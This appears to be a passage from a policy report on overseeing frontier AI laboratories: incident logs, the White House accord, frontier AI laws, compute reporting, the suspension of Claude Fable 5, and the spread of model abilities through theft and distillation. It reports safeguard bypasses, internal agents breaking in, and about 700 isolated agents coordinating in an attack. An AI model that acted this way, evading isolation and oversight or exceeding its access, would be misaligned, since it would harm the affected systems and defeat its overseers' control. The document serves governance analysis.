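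| The public model | How the released version behaves and how well its safeguards hold | Unreleased versions, and versions without safeguards |
| Internal models | What the most capable model can do | What staff and agents are using it for |
| Logs of internal agents | What the agents did, including break-ins | Anything the company didn't log |
| Computing records | How much computing each project used | Whether the company labeled its projects honestly |

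Most outside testing so far has been of the first two kinds. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them soon afterwards. Even a long test of a finished model leaves gaps, though this doesn't show that the testing was useless, since no tester had found a general way past the safeguards.

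The Medicare breach would have been visible in logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used logs to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, though METR knew which incident to look for.

*Illustration 20.* Suppose a laboratory's agents make a billion runs in a year, and 100 of those runs involve a break-in. An auditor who reads a million randomly chosen runs has about a 10 percent chance of finding even one break-in.

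Auditors would therefore need software to screen all the logs, which is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 GPUs and its own AI models. These figures are consistent with each other, at about $3 per GPU-hour. A year of this would cost more than $180 million, about two fifths of the budget that the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027. An auditor would probably have to borrow the laboratory's chips and models, and so would depend on the company it was checking.

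### Binding duties and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. The companies will monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs.

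The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding." It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The auditors report their findings to the company's board, and nothing in these four layers provides for sending them to a government. An outside auditor could therefore give a board early warning of a problem without informing the authority.

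The companies have since agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 4, says that each will form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. The board committees "will aim" to meet by January 31, 2027. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by the same day, a month after the auditors start work.

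Several laws impose duties that don't depend on the companies' goodwill.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the authority learns | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Which models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and serious incidents | The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing |
| California's frontier law | In force | Safety plans, and critical incidents within 15 days of discovery | Fines only |
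| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | Fines only |
| White House accord | Voluntary | What companies choose to share | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Incidents and independent audits | The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use |

Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. Unlike the accord, these laws penalize developers that fail to report, but they still depend on the developer to discover and describe what happened. Under California's 15-day limit, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but it would have gone to officials in California rather than Australia. OpenAI probably would not have had to file one, because California's definition of a critical incident centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic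 risk, and the agent had only copied files and statistics. Australia is considering its own requirement to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

The US Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and it could weaken state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two lead sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican cosponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control Congress from January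 but will still face a Republican president.

Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would burden small businesses in particular. This worry is reasonable for AI products in general, but much weaker for a law that applies only above 10^26 operations, because a training run of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

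Regulators can still use existing powers to force some disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and lawyers at Baker Botts expect it to compel testimony and documents. Such investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they are more useful for understanding a known incident than for detecting new ones.

### Figures that come from the laboratory

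The thresholds in these laws depend on training compute, which an outsider can estimate only with details from the developer. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect an unreported training run. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, from 2025.

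Grok 4 used about 50 times the EU's present threshold, so a laboratory training models of that size would be covered even if it reported a tenth of the true figure. It would no longer be covered if the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, as a proposal that Ansari cites recommends, because a tenth of Grok 4's estimated total is 5 × 10^25. Accurate figures matter much more for a rule that caps the size of training runs, because a laboratory at the frontier would be close to the cap.

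Cloud bills would narrow the uncertainty without removing it.

*Illustration 21.* A laboratory's bills show that it rented 100,000 H100s for a year. At 35 percent utilization, the chips performed about 1.1 × 10^27 operations. The laboratory says that a quarter of these operations went into its largest model and the rest into experiments and serving customers. If so, the training run used about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, but the bills are consistent with a run up to four times as large.

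Stock market listings may help here. Anthropic and OpenAI have both confidentially filed to go public, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts. Such disclosures made the number of chips CoreWeave holds much easier to estimate. A laboratory's accounts would probably show its total spending on computing, though not how it divides that spending among models.

Regulators also want to measure how far AI systems have taken over the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which publishes an index of this, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic defines the categories, holds the records and used its own models to make the ratings. The result also depends on how a company divides up its work.

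*Illustration 22.* A laboratory completes 1,000 research tasks, and AI leads 260 of them. If the AI-led tasks take 2 hours each and the other 740 take 6, AI-led work makes up 26 percent of the tasks but only about 10 percent of the hours.

Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits of AI-led research. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would regulate AI by ability instead of computing power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill's criteria include accelerating AI research and getting into secured systems without authorization. These abilities are closer to lawmakers' concerns than a count of operations is, but they are much harder to measure from outside.

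### Stopping a laboratory by law

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The department lifted the order on June 30.

The government had acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. If 1 percent of attempts still succeeded, independently, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity to the government, and The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*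 says the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

The order is the clearest evidence that a government can deny access at the laboratory. It took effect within hours, whereas a control on lithography machines takes years to affect a model. Compliance was also easy to verify because customers could see that the service had stopped.

A halt to training would be much harder to confirm. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and announced a broader pause in September. Its cloud providers might have noticed a large job stopping, but the public had only the company's announcements as evidence.

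It is less clear whether the June order kept a dangerous ability from anyone. Anthropic says, based on its own tests, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, effective exclusion was close to zero for those vulnerabilities.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two principles the government might have been applying. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The first principle keeps controls rare and spares American companies pointless costs. The second is easier to administer and doesn't require proof that may come too late, since an ability can't be recalled once it has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.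 Hoefer doubts that agencies have the expertise to apply the first principle well, and he notes that there is no published standard linking test results to restrictions.

He also points out that export law fits a hosted model awkwardly. Its rules cover sending someone a file or a dataset, but when a foreigner types a question into a chatbot, the export might be the model's weights, the computation or the ability. The order is not public, so its legal reasoning is unknown.

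Governments can use the same power for other purposes. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, after a dispute over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the label, but a federal judge in a separate case paused it. Governments can also act without a formal order. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and that OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default."

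Lawmakers have proposed clearer powers. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders, and a Senate draft would let the government block releases while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. None of these proposals would apply to a laboratory in a country that refused to cooperate.

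If a laboratory defied an order, a government could cut off its rented computing, but this would not work against Google, which trains in its own data centers.

### Keeping others from the models

A laboratory can comply fully with regulation and still fail to keep its model's abilities from spreading, most simply through models with open weights. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of these trail the frontier by about four months. If that average held for every ability, an order keeping a closed model off the market for four months would expire at about the time anyone could download an equivalent. Four months is a rough guide, because some abilities probably take longer to spread and open models may do better on public tests than in practice.

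Theft has the same effect on a closed model. A model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 3.6 hours. If the laboratory limited traffic out of the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 15 days, giving the security team more time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a hard drive.

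A competitor can also learn from a model without having its weights, through a method called distillation. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

*Illustration 23.* A developer collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each at $25 per million tokens, which costs $500,000. If the developer spreads them across 10,000 accounts, each account receives 1,000 answers, which could pass for one busy programmer's usage.

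Distillation doesn't transfer everything, and the competitor still needs a capable model to start from. But the laboratory has to sell answers to make money, so it can't prevent distillation completely. Hoefer mentions a report that the June order came partly from fear that a China-linked group with access to Mythos would distill it. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

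### The case for acting closest to the harm

Some people would regulate laboratories first because they are closest to the conduct that matters. Unlike a chip factory or a cloud provider, a laboratory can test its model, add safeguards and hold back a release. The repair of Fable 5 is good evidence for this view, because the laboratory trained a new classifier in under three weeks, which no chip seller could have done.

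But the company that knows the most also has the strongest reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares, and news of a rogue agent could lower the price. The authority learns what a laboratory knows from being close to the harm only if the law requires disclosure, an auditor reports it, or the company discloses it out of conscience.

The view is therefore persuasive for duties that concern a model's behavior, such as safety tests, incident reports and rules on internal deployment, because no one else in the supply chain has the necessary information. It is much weaker for a cap on training, which needs a measurement that the laboratory doesn't control, and for a ban aimed at a hostile country, whose laboratories are outside the authority's jurisdiction.

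### Grades

These grades are for a rule that governs the laboratory, with cloud providers and outside auditors as third parties.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low | The companies are easy to find, but an authority learns about internal models mainly from the companies |
| Excludability | Medium | A government can shut down a domestic laboratory's service in a day, but similar abilities spread through open weights, theft and distillation |
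| Quantifiability | Low | Training compute and AI's share of research are the laboratory's own figures |

Detectability would rise to medium if auditors with access to internal logs reported to the authority as well as to the board. Quantifiability could rise to medium for laboratories that rent their computing, because their providers hold separate records. It would stay low for Google, which supplies its own computing and would be checking itself.

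Excludability is the hardest of the three criteria to grade. It is high if the aim is only to take a hosted model offline, but low once a developer has published the weights. The only evidence for the high grade is a single order, which Anthropic obeyed the same day. No government has yet tried to make an unwilling laboratory stop a training run or stop using a model internally.
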